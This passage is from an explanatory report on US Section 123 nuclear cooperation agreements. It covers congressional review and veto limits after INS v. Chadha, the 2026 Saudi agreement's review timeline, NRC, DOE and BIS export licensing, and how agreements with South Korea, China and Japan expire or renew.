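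Congress's failure to block a set of arms sales in 2019 shows how hard it is to override a veto. President Trump had bypassed the usual review to sell more than $8 billion of weapons to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The Senate voted 53 to 45 for the first of 22 resolutions against the sales, according to Daily Sabah's *US Senate votes to block Saudi arms sales* (2019). Both houses then passed resolutions that Trump vetoed. In July the Senate voted 45 to 40 to override, as The Times of Israel's *Senate fails in bid to block Trump from selling arms to Saudis* reported. With 85 senators voting, that was 12 votes short of the two-thirds needed, so the sales went ahead.

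The president can also veto resolutions disapproving arms sales, which come under a different statute. Bills now before Congress would let it disapprove AI chip sales, but the president could veto those resolutions too.

### How a deportation case weakened Congress

In October 1974, a few months after India's nuclear test, Congress gave itself the power to reject large nuclear agreements by concurrent resolution. The President cannot veto a concurrent resolution, so Congress intended to be able to block an agreement without the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. It kept this power in 1978.

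*INS v. Chadha* was an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but immigration law allowed either house of Congress to reverse such a decision. The House did so in 1975, and Chadha challenged the law.

In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour by seven votes to two. It held that the House had been legislating, because its vote changed a person's legal rights. Under the Constitution, Congress can legislate only if both houses pass a measure and present it to the President to sign or veto. The House had acted alone and presented nothing to the President. Justice White objected in his dissent that the decision would invalidate nearly 200 similar provisions in other laws.

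A concurrent resolution passes both houses, so it meets the first condition, but it never goes to the President. Two weeks later the Court affirmed a lower court's decision against a veto of that kind. The power to reject nuclear agreements by concurrent resolution had become very hard to defend.

In July 1985, days before Reagan submitted the China agreement, Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution of disapproval for ordinary agreements. This made the procedure constitutional, but because the President can veto a joint resolution, blocking an agreement now required in practice two-thirds of each house instead of a majority. For exempted agreements, Congress now required a joint resolution of approval. *Chadha* does not prevent this, because a law may bar the President from acting until Congress passes another law.

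Congress chose to let ordinary agreements take effect unless it disapproves them. This means it doesn't have to vote on each one, but it has less control than if every agreement needed its approval. The choice is understandable for a partner such as Canada, but it gives the President the same advantage when the partner is Saudi Arabia.

### Why the Saudi review lasted into December

President Trump submitted the Saudi agreement on 24 August 2026, so a review of 90 calendar days would have ended on 22 November. The review was still running when AGSI published its article on 3 December. The article mistakenly dates the submission to 24 July, but 90 calendar days from then would have ended even earlier, in October.

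The 90-day count began when the agreement entered the Senate's record on 14 September, three weeks after the submission, according to a Reuters report relayed in Israel National News' *Senate secures vote on Trump’s Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The other dates are consistent with this starting point.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Day of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | Trump submits the agreement | Not started |
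| 14 September | The agreement enters the Senate's record | 0 |
| 14 October | The 30-day consultation period ends | 30 |
| 15 October | Senators Merkley and Markey introduce a resolution of disapproval | 31 |
| 29 November | The committee's 45 days end | 76 |
| 13 December | The review ends | 90 |

The late start has two possible explanations. Mascaro (2026), in *U.S. Senate left unfinished business when the left for vacation*, reported that senators had departed on 8 August and would return in September. If they had adjourned under a concurrent resolution, the days before their return would not count. Otherwise, the Senate may have treated the agreement as submitted when it was recorded. The first explanation is more consistent with Kerr and Nikitin's statement that the period normally begins on the day the President transmits the agreement, while the second matches Reuters' count from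 the recording date. Both lead to 13 December. WPXI gives 14 December, possibly because it treats the first day differently in its count.

The House's autumn break did not delay the deadline. Speaker Mike Johnson sent members home on 16 September until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*. There are exactly 90 calendar days from 14 September to 13 December, so the days of the break were counted. Representatives were away for more than half of the "continuous session".

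Merkley accused the administration of choosing its dates to prevent a vote, according to Jewish Insider's *Merkley, Markey move to force vote on Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The evidence for a deliberate plan is mixed. Submitting the agreement in August gained the administration nothing, because the count did not start until 14 September. The House's absence helped the administration far more, but that was Johnson's decision. But Just Security had expected a submission in late February or early March, and an uninterrupted count from then would have ended around the start of June, long before the elections.

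The administration also had little time to spare before the old Congress expired on 3 January 2027. If the count had begun after about 5 October, it could not have finished by then and would have started again in the new Congress, where, as AGSI notes, Democrats had won both chambers.

### The resolutions against the Saudi agreement

House Democrats acted first, when Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and three colleagues announced a resolution of disapproval on 17 September. In the Senate, Merkley and four other Democrats worked with Republicans to arrange a vote, and The Jerusalem Post reported their announcement on 2 October in *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13*. They had to arrange the vote, which suggests that the procedure is less automatic in practice than it is on paper.

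Merkley and Markey introduced their resolution on 15 October. The Senate could consider it after 29 November, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (Krakoff, 2026), a release from Merkley's office. By 1 December the two senators expected a vote on 3 December or early the following week. As of 3 December, the Senate had not voted.

Congressional aides from both parties expected a close Senate vote. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called the idea that Saudi Arabia would use the technology peacefully "an adorable thought", while Senator John Cornyn rejected comparisons with Iran as "a false equivalency". Officials from the State and Energy Departments briefed senators and their staff several times in November. IAEA head Rafael Grossi, who has called the inspection terms satisfactory, briefed Democratic senators on 2 December.

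Senate passage alone would not have blocked the agreement. Merkley conceded that the House could not vote before the deadline, and The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* described the resolution as unlikely to win majorities in both houses. The resolution's sponsors said they wanted members to go on record.

By then Congress may have had too little time left to stop the agreement. According to Kerr and Nikitin, a resolution of disapproval must become law within the 60 days. The Constitution gives the President ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. For Congress to have one day to override a veto by 13 December, the resolution would have had to reach Trump by 1 December, two days after the Senate committee's time ran out. If Congress had waited for the committees and Trump had used all his time, it could have missed the deadline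 even with two-thirds of both houses in favor.

Once the review ends, the agreement can enter into force, but only after the two governments exchange letters. Trump has suggested that he may withhold the US letter until Saudi Arabia establishes relations with Israel. Congress cannot use the review to impose or remove that condition.

### What has worked instead

No resolution of disapproval has ever stopped a civil nuclear cooperation agreement, Reuters noted in September, although Congress had passed dozens of such resolutions on other subjects. The China agreement faced opposition in 1985, but Congress let it through on conditions that blocked American nuclear exports for more than 12 years.

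The agreement with Russia is the best evidence that Congress's review can cause delay. The two governments signed it in Moscow on 6 May 2008, and President George W. Bush sent it to Congress a week later. Many members objected because Russia was helping Iran's nuclear programme. In August, while the review was under way, Russia went to war with Georgia. Bush told Congress on 8 September that his finding in favour of the agreement was no longer in effect, which withdrew the agreement from consideration.

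President Obama resubmitted the agreement on 10 May 2010. He argued that Georgia need no longer be an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating more on Iran. Congress didn't reject the agreement, which entered into force in January 2011. The second review took about seven months, compared with less than four for the Saudi agreement, because Congress's long breaks in 2010 didn't count toward the review period.

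The war, rather than Congress, was the main reason Bush withdrew the 2008 agreement, and he could probably have sustained a veto. But because of the waiting period, the agreement was not yet in force when the war began, so he could withdraw it without ending cooperation that had already started. The threat of an embarrassing vote gave him another reason to withdraw it.

Congress has more power when a President wants it to pass a law. India's agreement needed a law in 2008, and Congress used that law to require presidents to keep its two foreign affairs committees "fully and currently informed" about negotiations for any new or amended agreement. This requirement still applies to agreements with other countries.

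Congress can also approve an ordinary agreement by passing a special law, outside the usual review, as it did for Norway in 2016. Such a law can help an uncontroversial partner near the end of a Congress, when final adjournment would restart the waiting period. A majority can pass it, and the President has good reason to sign. If an agreement is controversial, members can ask for conditions in return for passing the law, but a President who expects the waiting period to end without Congress blocking the agreement has no need to bargain.

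### Oversight or notice?

Congress skipped some of the oversight that the law provides for on the Saudi agreement. The committees are supposed to hold hearings, but on 30 November the Arms Control Association complained in *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) that there had been no public ones. Members can get answers from officials in private briefings, but those answers don't go on the record and outside experts can't challenge them. The 45-day rule stops a committee from blocking a resolution by never acting on it, but a committee faces no penalty for ignoring an agreement for those 45 days.

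Secrecy made the agreement harder to scrutinize. The 16 Democratic and two Republican senators who asked for the two side letters in September said they knew of no precedent for withholding such documents, according to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*. The administration refused their request. Merkley has read the letters and sees no reason for them to be secret, but he can't explain why without revealing their contents.

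Trump's announcement of the agreement in July also surprised members of Congress, according to The Straits Times, despite the duty to keep the committees informed. Members had some warning, because the administration had sent its report on the missing Additional Protocol eight months earlier.

The review still required the administration to submit the agreement, the bilateral safeguards text and an assessment of the risks, and it gave critics more than three months to read them before the agreement could take effect. A group of 24 non-proliferation experts urged Congress to oppose the agreement or attach conditions. AIPAC, the main pro-Israel lobbying group, recommended rejection. Without a waiting period, much of this argument would have come after the agreement was in force.

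The procedure therefore gives Congress only a very weak veto over an ordinary agreement. It works better as compulsory notice with a delay, and the delay can matter if events change or a President is already unsure. Calling the result congressional approval would be misleading, because an agreement can take effect even if most members of both houses vote against it.

Markey and Merkley have asked for a more useful safeguard in the Saudi case, a written promise that the administration will not transfer enrichment technology after the two-year study without a second review and vote. The administration had not agreed by early December. Without that promise, officials might approve enrichment through a subsequent arrangement, which does not require a vote in Congress.

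The new Congress could try to pass a law requiring a second vote, and KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* notes that members can also impose other conditions this way. Trump could veto a separate bill, but he would find it harder to reject conditions inside a spending or defence bill that he needed. Congress earlier used this method to restrict export financing for Saudi nuclear projects. Such a bill could pass after the agreement took effect, but by then American companies might have signed contracts and would have reason to lobby against it.

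## Which licences are still needed once an agreement is in force?

An agreement permits nuclear trade in general, but a company still needs separate permission for nearly everything it sends. The NRC licenses exports of reactors, their main parts and nuclear material under Part 110 of Title 10 of the federal regulations. The Energy Department authorises exports of technology and technical help under Part 810. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, licenses dual-use goods. It also issues the single licence that AI chips need.

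| | NRC, Part 110 | Energy Department, Part 810 | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Reactors, reactor parts, fuel and other nuclear material | Unclassified nuclear technology, training and advice | Goods, software and technology with nuclear and ordinary uses |
| Who decides | The NRC; its commissioners in person for reactors | The Secretary of Energy | BIS officials |
| Other agencies | For major exports, the State Department must first report that the executive branch approves | The State Department must concur; the NRC, Commerce and Defense give advice | State, Defense and Energy may review applications |
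| Legal test | The criteria in Sections 127 and 128, and no harm to "the common defense and security" | Not "inimical to the interest of the United States" | Case by case, including the risk of diversion to nuclear explosives |
| Time | 60 days for the executive branch, then 60 for the NRC, both extendable | A 30-day target since May 2025, with large exclusions | 90 days to decide or pass a dispute to the President |

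### Reactors and fuel

The NRC sends an application for a reactor, a major part or a significant amount of weapons-usable material to the State, Energy, Defense and Commerce Departments. They have 60 days to reach a joint view, according to PolicyRisk's *Export Licensing Procedures*, a summary of Section 126 of the Atomic Energy Act. The Secretary of State can allow more time by telling Congress. If the departments do not recommend approval, the NRC must refuse the licence. If they do, the NRC makes its own findings, and if it has not decided after 60 days, it must give the applicant its reasons in writing. After 120 days the President may take over the application. An application could therefore clear both reviews in four months, but neither deadline forces the NRC to decide.

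NRC staff handle routine applications, but eCFR's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* requires the five commissioners to review any reactor export, most assistance with enrichment or reprocessing, and the first export to a country since March 1978 of nuclear fuel or other material for nuclear use.

Some exports need no application because the NRC has issued "general licences" that any company may use. One covers lesser reactor parts, such as steam generators, for 35 destinations. These include New Zealand, which has no Section 123 agreement, but not the UAE, which has had one since 2009. If the parts a company ships add up to an essentially complete reactor, it needs a specific licence, which names the exporter, the goods and their purpose, and has an expiry date.

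### Why the law asks twice

Most of the criteria that the NRC applies to reactors and fuel repeat promises that the partner has already made in its agreement.

| Export criterion | Matching paragraph of Section 123a | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards on the export | (1) | The agreement's promise outlasts the agreement |
| No nuclear explosives | (3) | The agreement also bans other military uses |
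| Adequate physical security | (6) | The criterion also covers the exported reactor |
| No retransfer without US consent | (5) | The agreement also covers restricted data |
| No reprocessing without US consent | (7) | The agreement also covers enrichment |
| The same terms for anything built with sensitive American technology | (9) | Little |
| IAEA safeguards on all peaceful activities of a non-nuclear-weapon state (Section 128) | (2) | The NRC checks this at the time of export |

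The right of return in paragraph (4) and the storage rule in paragraph (8) have no counterpart among the criteria.

The repetition was useful in 1978 because most existing agreements lacked the new terms and Congress wanted to apply them to the next shipment. It still matters because an agreement may run for 30 years. If a partner expelled IAEA inspectors in the twelfth year, the cutoff in Section 129 would begin only if the President made a formal finding, and a President who valued the relationship might delay. But the NRC could not find that the safeguards criteria were met, so new reactor and fuel licences would stop unless the President openly overrode it.

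For a partner in good standing, the repeated check is fairly light. The NRC bases its findings on "a reasonable judgment of the assurances provided" and other information the government holds. It doesn't send inspectors to confirm each point. When a country has received similar exports before, the NRC mainly needs to establish that nothing important has changed.

### Tarapur: who has the last word?

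The Tarapur power station, north of Bombay, has two American-built reactors that began operating in 1969. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States was to supply their enriched fuel for 30 years. IAEA safeguards covered the station, but India would not accept them on all its nuclear plants. Under the 1978 Act, India would therefore lose its American fuel when the grace period for existing customers ended.

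In April 1978 the NRC split evenly on whether to license a fuel shipment to India. President Carter authorised the shipment, and Congress did not block it. By 1980 two more applications were waiting, for about 38 tons of fuel in total. The safeguards condition applied to any application filed after 10 September 1979, and to any earlier application whose first shipment would leave after 10 March 1980. India's supplier had applied before the September cutoff, but no fuel had left by 10 March. The State Department argued that the exports were still exempt because the shipments could reasonably have left before the March deadline. On 16 May 1980 the commissioners voted 5 to 0 that they could not issue the licences.

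When the NRC cannot make the required findings for an export that the executive branch supports, it must publish its decision and send the application to the President. The President can then authorise the export by executive order if refusing it would be "seriously prejudicial" to American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defence and security. Carter signed such an order on 19 June. He argued that a refusal could give India an excuse to drop the safeguards at Tarapur and reprocess the American fuel already there. He also wanted better relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

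Senator John Glenn, one of the main sponsors of the 1978 Act, led the opposition. He and his allies argued that if India could refuse full safeguards and still receive fuel, other governments would conclude that the condition was negotiable. The House passed a resolution against the export by 298 to 98 on 18 September, but the Senate rejected it by 48 to 46 six days later. Both houses had to pass the resolution to block the export, so the order stood.

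The President could therefore override the NRC, but its refusal forced Carter to defend the export in public and gave Congress 60 days of continuous session to reverse his decision. Congress would find it harder to reverse such a decision today, because since *Chadha* it would probably have to pass a law over the President's veto.

India still refused full safeguards after Carter's victory. In 1982 the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead, so the United States upheld its condition while India kept its reactors running without meeting it.

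### Designs, training and advice

Part 810 covers transfers of nuclear know-how, such as when an engineer explains a reactor design to a foreign customer. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Conference* page describes two routes. For destinations on a published list, companies may share ordinary reactor technology under a "general authorisation" and report it afterwards. For other destinations, they need a "specific authorisation", which the Secretary of Energy grants case by case. Technology for enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium fuel and heavy water production always needs a specific authorisation, even for listed destinations such as Canada.

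A Section 123 agreement helps a country get onto the list but does not guarantee it. Morgan Lewis' *DOE Adds Thailand to Part 810 ‘Generally Authorized’ Destination List* (2026) points out that China and Russia have agreements but are not listed. The Energy Department also considers a country's non-proliferation record and the size of its nuclear trade with the United States. It must also consult the Director of National Intelligence on transfers to China or Russia.

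Between December 2017 and February 2019 the department granted seven specific authorisations for Saudi Arabia, years before the two governments signed anything under Section 123.

### Selling one reactor

Suppose an American company sells a large power reactor to Saudi Arabia after the agreement takes effect. *Critical US Export Controls For Civil Nuclear Power Projects*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe, warns that one project can fall under all three sets of rules and that the first obligations may arise while a company is still preparing its bid.

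| Item | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design data | Specific authorisation from the Energy Department | Saudi Arabia is not on the Part 810 list |
| Pressure vessel | Specific NRC licence | The rules treat the vessel alone as a nuclear facility |
| First fuel load | A further specific NRC licence | A licence for equipment never covers nuclear material |
| Turbine controls | BIS licence, if the particular item needs one | The steam turbine and generator are outside the NRC's definition of a reactor facility |
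| Operator training | Specific authorisation from the Energy Department | Training transfers technical knowledge |

Suppliers export design data first, because the customer needs them to judge a bid. Sharing the data on a video call, in a shared folder or in conversation with a foreign employee in an American office can count as an export. The pressure vessel may follow years later, and its export licence requires the agreement to be in force.

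Even one fuel assembly would require the agreement. The NRC calculates effective kilograms for ordinary reactor fuel by multiplying its weight by the square of its enrichment. An assembly with 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent comes to 460 × 0.04², or about 0.74 effective kilograms, which is roughly 245 times the limit of 0.003. If another country, such as Australia, had attached conditions to the uranium, that country's government might also have to consent before the uranium left the United States.

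The rules on training are more complicated than the table suggests. The general authorisation that covers foreigners at American plants applies only to people working for an American employer, so Saudi operators employed by their own utility would not qualify. A training simulator would need separate clearance from BIS. Once the reactor was running under safeguards, American engineers could advise on operational safety more easily. eCFR's *Generally authorized activities* allows such help if the Energy Department approves it in writing within 45 days of notice.

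The turbine controls may be the simplest item, since some industrial equipment needs no individual licence for some destinations. When a licence is needed, BIS can consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle an application or send their disagreement to the President.

### Permission after delivery

Export licences cover shipment to the buyer. If Saudi Arabia later wanted to send used American fuel abroad for reprocessing, it would need a subsequent arrangement under Section 131. The Secretary of Energy decides, with the State Department's concurrence and after consulting the Defense Department and the NRC, which votes on export licences but not on subsequent arrangements.

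Kerr and Nikitin explain that Section 131 also covers arrangements for storing used fuel, applying safeguards and protecting material, and anything else the President considers important for preventing proliferation. A stricter procedure, which includes a report to Congress, applies when a partner wants to reprocess used fuel or move more than 500 grams of plutonium separated from it. In an emergency, the President can shorten the waiting period to 15 calendar days.

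One approval can cover a large amount of plutonium. In 1988 Japan obtained advance consent to ship plutonium home by sea, and under that consent the *Akatsuki Maru* carried about 1.5 tonnes from France to Japan in the winter of 1992–93, some 3,000 times the 500-gram threshold. Congress had its chance to object in 1988, more than four years before the ship arrived.

### Faster licensing since 2025

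American reactor companies have complained for decades that Part 810 is too slow. The Nuclear Energy Institute, their trade association, has said that a specific authorisation can take more than a year, while competitors from Russia or South Korea get quicker answers from governments that want the sale. GAO found in 2014 that the Energy Department often missed its targets for reviewing applications.

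The Department of Energy had meanwhile been rewriting Part 810 for the first time since 1986. Its notice in the *Federal Register* cited new markets in China, the Middle East and Eastern Europe and the growing number of foreign vendors. Steptoe's *Department of Energy Issues Final Rule on Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy* reports that companies wanted particular countries on the list of generally approved destinations. The 2015 rule included such a list and eased the terms for safety work, but kept case-by-case review for the rest.

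In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14299, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025). It directs the State Department to pursue at least 20 new Section 123 agreements by the end of the 120th Congress in January 2029, and gives the Energy Department 30 days to decide each application to export nuclear technology.

An application could meet the 30-day target and still take a year, because the 30 days begin only when the application is complete and the department has finished its own analysis. They also exclude time spent waiting for the State Department's concurrence and for the foreign government's written promises about peaceful use and retransfer.

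Adding countries to the general list saves more time, because companies then need no advance approval. The Secretary of Energy approved the Philippines and Singapore on 4 September 2025 (Department of Energy, *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities*), and the change took effect on 24 November (PolicyRisk, *DOE Unlocks Nuclear Tech Aid for Philippines and Singapore*). A first Part 810 filing could require up to 40 hours of legal help, according to the same PolicyRisk article. Thailand followed in spring 2026, bringing the list to 51 destinations (Department of Energy, 2026). The department is also automating more of its online application system.

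All three countries already had agreements in force but still waited about nine to fourteen months to be added to the list. Saudi Arabia could wait much longer, because its refusal of the Additional Protocol would count against it when the department reviews its non-proliferation record.

Non-proliferation specialists reply to the industry that technology deserves a slow review because nobody can take it back. The right of return covers a pump or a fuel assembly, but not an engineer's knowledge. Penalties for violations are also weak. The Energy Department's maximum civil penalty was $112,131 per violation in 2022, which is trivial beside a reactor contract worth billions. Steptoe notes, however, that the government may also restrict a company's use of export authorisations.

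The specialists' argument is strongest for enrichment and reprocessing, which the general list excludes anyway. For ordinary reactor technology going to a country with a good record, the companies have the better case, and the additions since 2025 mostly address it. The question is harder for new customers without such a record. Much of their remaining delay may come from waiting for the foreign government's written promises, and the United States would give up part of its control if it stopped requiring them first.

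## What happens when an agreement expires?

When a Section 123 agreement expires, the NRC can no longer license exports of new reactors, major reactor parts or fuel to the partner country. The partner must still keep the American goods it already has under safeguards and out of weapons. Renewal clauses keep many agreements from expiring. The table groups the 26 agreements listed by Kerr and Nikitin according to what happens at the end of the term.

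| Design | Partners, with the year the listed term ends |
|---|---|
| Fixed term: trade stops unless the governments act (15) | Argentina 2027; Brazil, Kazakhstan and Ukraine 2029; Indonesia 2031; UAE 2039; Russia 2041; China 2045; Norway 2047; United Kingdom 2050; Mexico 2052; IAEA, Philippines and Singapore 2054; Thailand 2055 |
| Automatic extension, by ten years for India and five for the rest (9) | Morocco 2021; Turkey 2023; Euratom 2026; Switzerland 2028; Canada 2030; South Korea 2035; Australia 2040; Vietnam 2044; India 2048 |
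| Continues until a party ends it (2) | Japan, whose first term ended in 2018; Taiwan |

### Which agreements are running out

For most fixed-term agreements, the two governments have to negotiate a new one, which then goes to Congress for the full review. Argentina's and Brazil's agreements can be extended if both sides agree, and those with the Philippines and Singapore require talks about an extension at least two years before they expire. An extension would probably still go to Congress, as Norway's did in 2016.

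Some fixed-term agreements expire without being renewed. The Arms Control Association once listed Egypt's agreement, due to end in December 2021, as the next to expire without renewal terms, and Egypt is no longer in the table. Egypt had already ordered its power reactors from Russia, so it had little reason to renew quickly. South Africa is also absent from the table, although President Biden sent Congress a proposed agreement with it in September 2022.

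The US agreement with Euratom reached the end of its initial 30-year term on 12 April 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* lists the agreement with "rolling 5-year extensions", and in September Kerr and Nikitin still counted it as active. It should run to April 2031 on its 1995 terms, without a new text or review by Congress. Morocco's agreement reached the end of another five-year period in May 2026.

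Six more agreements reach the end of their current terms between now and the start of 2030. Switzerland's (June 2028) and Canada's (1 January 2030) will extend automatically, but Argentina's (October 2027), Ukraine's (May 2029), Brazil's (September 2029) and Kazakhstan's (November 2029) will not. Argentina's is the most urgent. If its renewal needs the usual 90 days of review, the review must start by mid-July 2027, or earlier if Congress formally adjourns for the summer.

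Argentina and Brazil are also the two partners without an Additional Protocol, so renewal would be an obvious time to ask for one. But Section 1264 exempts both countries as existing partners, so negotiators have little legal leverage.

### Why the date matters

If an agreement has a fixed term, nuclear trade stops when it expires unless both governments negotiate a renewal. The government that would lose more from a lapse is under more pressure to make concessions. If the agreement extends automatically, the old terms continue by default, so a government that likes them can wait. The other can still propose an amendment or give notice to end the agreement. But ending all nuclear trade is a drastic way to change one clause, so its partner has reason to doubt a threat to do so.

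Euratom had resisted renegotiation since 1978, but it signed a new agreement with the United States in November 1995, shortly before the old one was due to expire at the end of the year. The deadline was not the only reason for the new agreement, but it put trade at risk in a way that the President's yearly extensions had not. The new agreement extends automatically, so there will be no similar deadline unless one side creates one.

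Congress also loses influence when an agreement extends automatically, because it has nothing to review. Even a fixed 30-year term gives Congress few chances to review the text. That may be tolerable for reactors, but 30 years would span many generations of AI chips.

### South Korea: a stopgap, a commission and a new promise

South Korea's previous agreement was due to expire in March 2014. The South Korean government wanted advance consent to enrich uranium and to reprocess used fuel. The country's storage ponds were filling up, it had begun exporting reactors and wanted to offer fuel with them, and it resented having fewer rights than Japan. The government was particularly interested in pyroprocessing, a method that uses molten salt and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements.

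American officials doubted that this mixture would do much to stop a government that wanted a bomb. They also worried that a South Korean plant would make it harder to insist that North Korea return to a promise it had broken. In a 1992 joint declaration, both Koreas had promised not to have enrichment or reprocessing plants.

In April 2013 the two governments gave up on meeting the deadline and agreed to extend the old agreement by two years, to March 2016. The extension required an act of Congress, which the House passed 407 to 0. South Korean companies were building four reactors in the UAE with American parts and technology, so a lapse would have hurt both them and their American suppliers. The extension protected that trade but also removed most of the pressure to settle the dispute quickly.

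The new agreement entered into force in November 2015. It set up the high-level commission that can consider South Korean enrichment. The commission also has a mandate to discuss used fuel, fuel supply, exports and security. The United States gave advance consent for the early steps of pyroprocessing research and for sending used fuel to Europe for reprocessing.

South Korea thus gained a procedure for requesting permission to enrich uranium, but the United States kept the right to refuse. This was a better result for the United States than it may have looked at the time, because ten years later South Korea still had no permission to enrich. South Korea did get a first term of only 20 years, but the agreement then renews automatically every five years, so the end of that term in 2035 will not force the United States to offer anything.

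The change came from a wider bargain outside the agreement, which Presidents Trump and Lee Jae Myung reached at a summit in October 2025. It also covered trade, South Korean investment in the United States and nuclear-powered submarines. In the joint fact sheet that followed, the United States promised to support the process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) reports that South Korea set up a team of ministries and nuclear agencies in January to prepare for the negotiations. South Korea wants to amend the agreement to get standing approval for both activities, so that it no longer needs American consent each time.

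*S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) reports that formal talks on carrying out the summit agreements began on 2 June. By mid-July, the enrichment and reprocessing talks were in difficulty and moving much more slowly than expected, according to *난항 겪는 '한·미 원자력 협상'...신뢰 회복이 관건* (유, 2026), a column on the South Korean news site Newspim.

The United States signed the Saudi agreement a little over a week later. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that Washington's willingness to consider Saudi enrichment strengthened South Korea's case. The argument is hard to dispute on commercial need. Saudi Arabia has no reactors in operation, while Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception* notes that South Korea runs 26 and needs fuel for about 40 once its export projects are included.

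But South Korea wants a plant of its own, whereas its officials expect any Saudi plant to be an American-run "black box". The Saudi terms are therefore a weaker precedent than the editorial suggests. Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the 2013–2015 talks, told the newspaper that no Section 123 agreement in the past 50 years had made an exception like the Saudi one. The Saudi text does go further, but the agreement he negotiated with South Korea had already left room for the United States to approve enrichment.

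South Korea's best argument for being allowed to enrich uranium may now be that the United States needs its companies to build reactors. The United States wants to quadruple its nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and needs companies with recent construction experience. On 29 October, an American official in Seoul called South Korean companies almost mandatory partners in expanding nuclear power in the United States and abroad (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). But the official also said that the existing agreement did not prevent these companies from taking part, so the United States can get their help without making concessions on enrichment.

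Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reports that, at the same briefing, the official saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but added that many issues remained. A year after the summit, South Korea had a political promise and a negotiation, but the agreement's text had not changed. Delay does the United States little harm while the agreement stays in force.

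### China: both sides use the deadline

The 1985 agreement with China, which the United States had kept out of use until 1998, was due to expire in December 2015. Expiry gave the United States a chance to strengthen the agreement's weak terms on consent and inspection. Its 2015 replacement contains clearer consent rights and ties American supplies to China's voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA. It also commits both governments to teach their companies about its terms and about export controls.

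China also gained long-term US consent to enrich American uranium to below 20 per cent and, subject to conditions, to reprocess fuel covered by the agreement. Neither government could easily let trade stop. Four Westinghouse reactors under construction in China still needed American parts and technical help, and Westinghouse hoped to sell more. China could use Russian and French suppliers or its own designs for later reactors, but not to finish these four.

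Critics inside and outside Congress worried that China's navy would benefit. The coolant pumps for the Westinghouse reactors came from Curtiss-Wright, which also makes pumps for American nuclear submarines. A pump for a large power station is far too big for a submarine, but the critics worried that Chinese engineers could learn from the design and build quieter pumps small enough for one. The agreement forbids military use, but while inspectors can find a missing pump, they have no way to check what engineers have learned from the design.

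Congress let the agreement with China take effect in October 2015. Three years later, the Energy Department concluded that China was seeking American nuclear technology for military use and restricted new transfers. It adopted a presumption of denial for new applications involving China General Nuclear, a state company that American prosecutors had accused of obtaining nuclear technology illegally.

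The government did this through its licensing powers, without changing the agreement. The United States can therefore tighten its practice before the agreement expires, which makes a long fixed term less risky for the supplier than for the buyer. Until 2045, China can press for looser American rules only by threatening to buy elsewhere or to leave on a year's notice.

### Japan: no deadline, and 45 tonnes of plutonium

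The advance consent Japan obtained in 1988 covered reprocessing at listed plants in Japan as well as in Europe. Japan already had a working reprocessing plant, so it was asking the United States to accept an existing programme, whereas South Korea later wanted help to start one. Congress found the 1988 agreement controversial but did not block it.

The agreement's first 30 years ended on 17 July 2018. Either government could have terminated it then by giving notice six months earlier, in January. Neither did, so the agreement and its advance consent continued. The two governments did not renegotiate the text or submit anything to Congress.

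Japan had about 47 tonnes of separated plutonium by then, most of it at the French and British plants that had reprocessed its used fuel. That was almost 5,900 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Japan had planned to use the plutonium as reactor fuel, but it shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and has restarted only some of them. Its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which has been under construction for decades, could separate about 8 tonnes a year at full capacity.

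American officials pressed Japan to deal with its plutonium stock. In July 2018, two weeks after the agreement's first term ended, Japan's Atomic Energy Commission announced that the stock would not grow beyond its current level and should fall. It has since fallen to about 45 tonnes. The policy should restrain how much plutonium the Rokkasho plant separates, but Japan could change it without breaching the agreement.

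Japan was the clearest winner of the three because it kept everything it had gained in 1988. If the agreement had needed replacing, the United States could have asked for a binding cap on Japan's plutonium stock, and Congress could have debated its size. But since 2018 the United States has been able to end the agreement at any time on six months' notice, and it may suspend the advance consent if it sees a serious proliferation or security risk. Either step would badly damage relations with a close ally, so Japan can probably rely on the consent as long as the alliance is sound.

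### The target of 20 new agreements

The Trump administration sees new agreements and renewals mainly as ways to open markets. President Trump's order of May 2025, published in the Federal Register, requires officials to "aggressively pursue" 20 new agreements by January 2029, but not necessarily to finish them. It separately requires them to renegotiate agreements that expire within a decade, so a renewed agreement with Argentina would not count towards the 20. In September 2025, Representative Keith Self of Texas proposed an amendment that would have made it a statutory duty to seek 20 agreements by 3 January 2029 (Self, 2025).

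In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the foreign affairs committees that he had negotiated five, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Democratic lawmakers express concerns over Saudi Arabia 123 agreement* (2026). "Negotiated" can mean several things short of an agreement in force:

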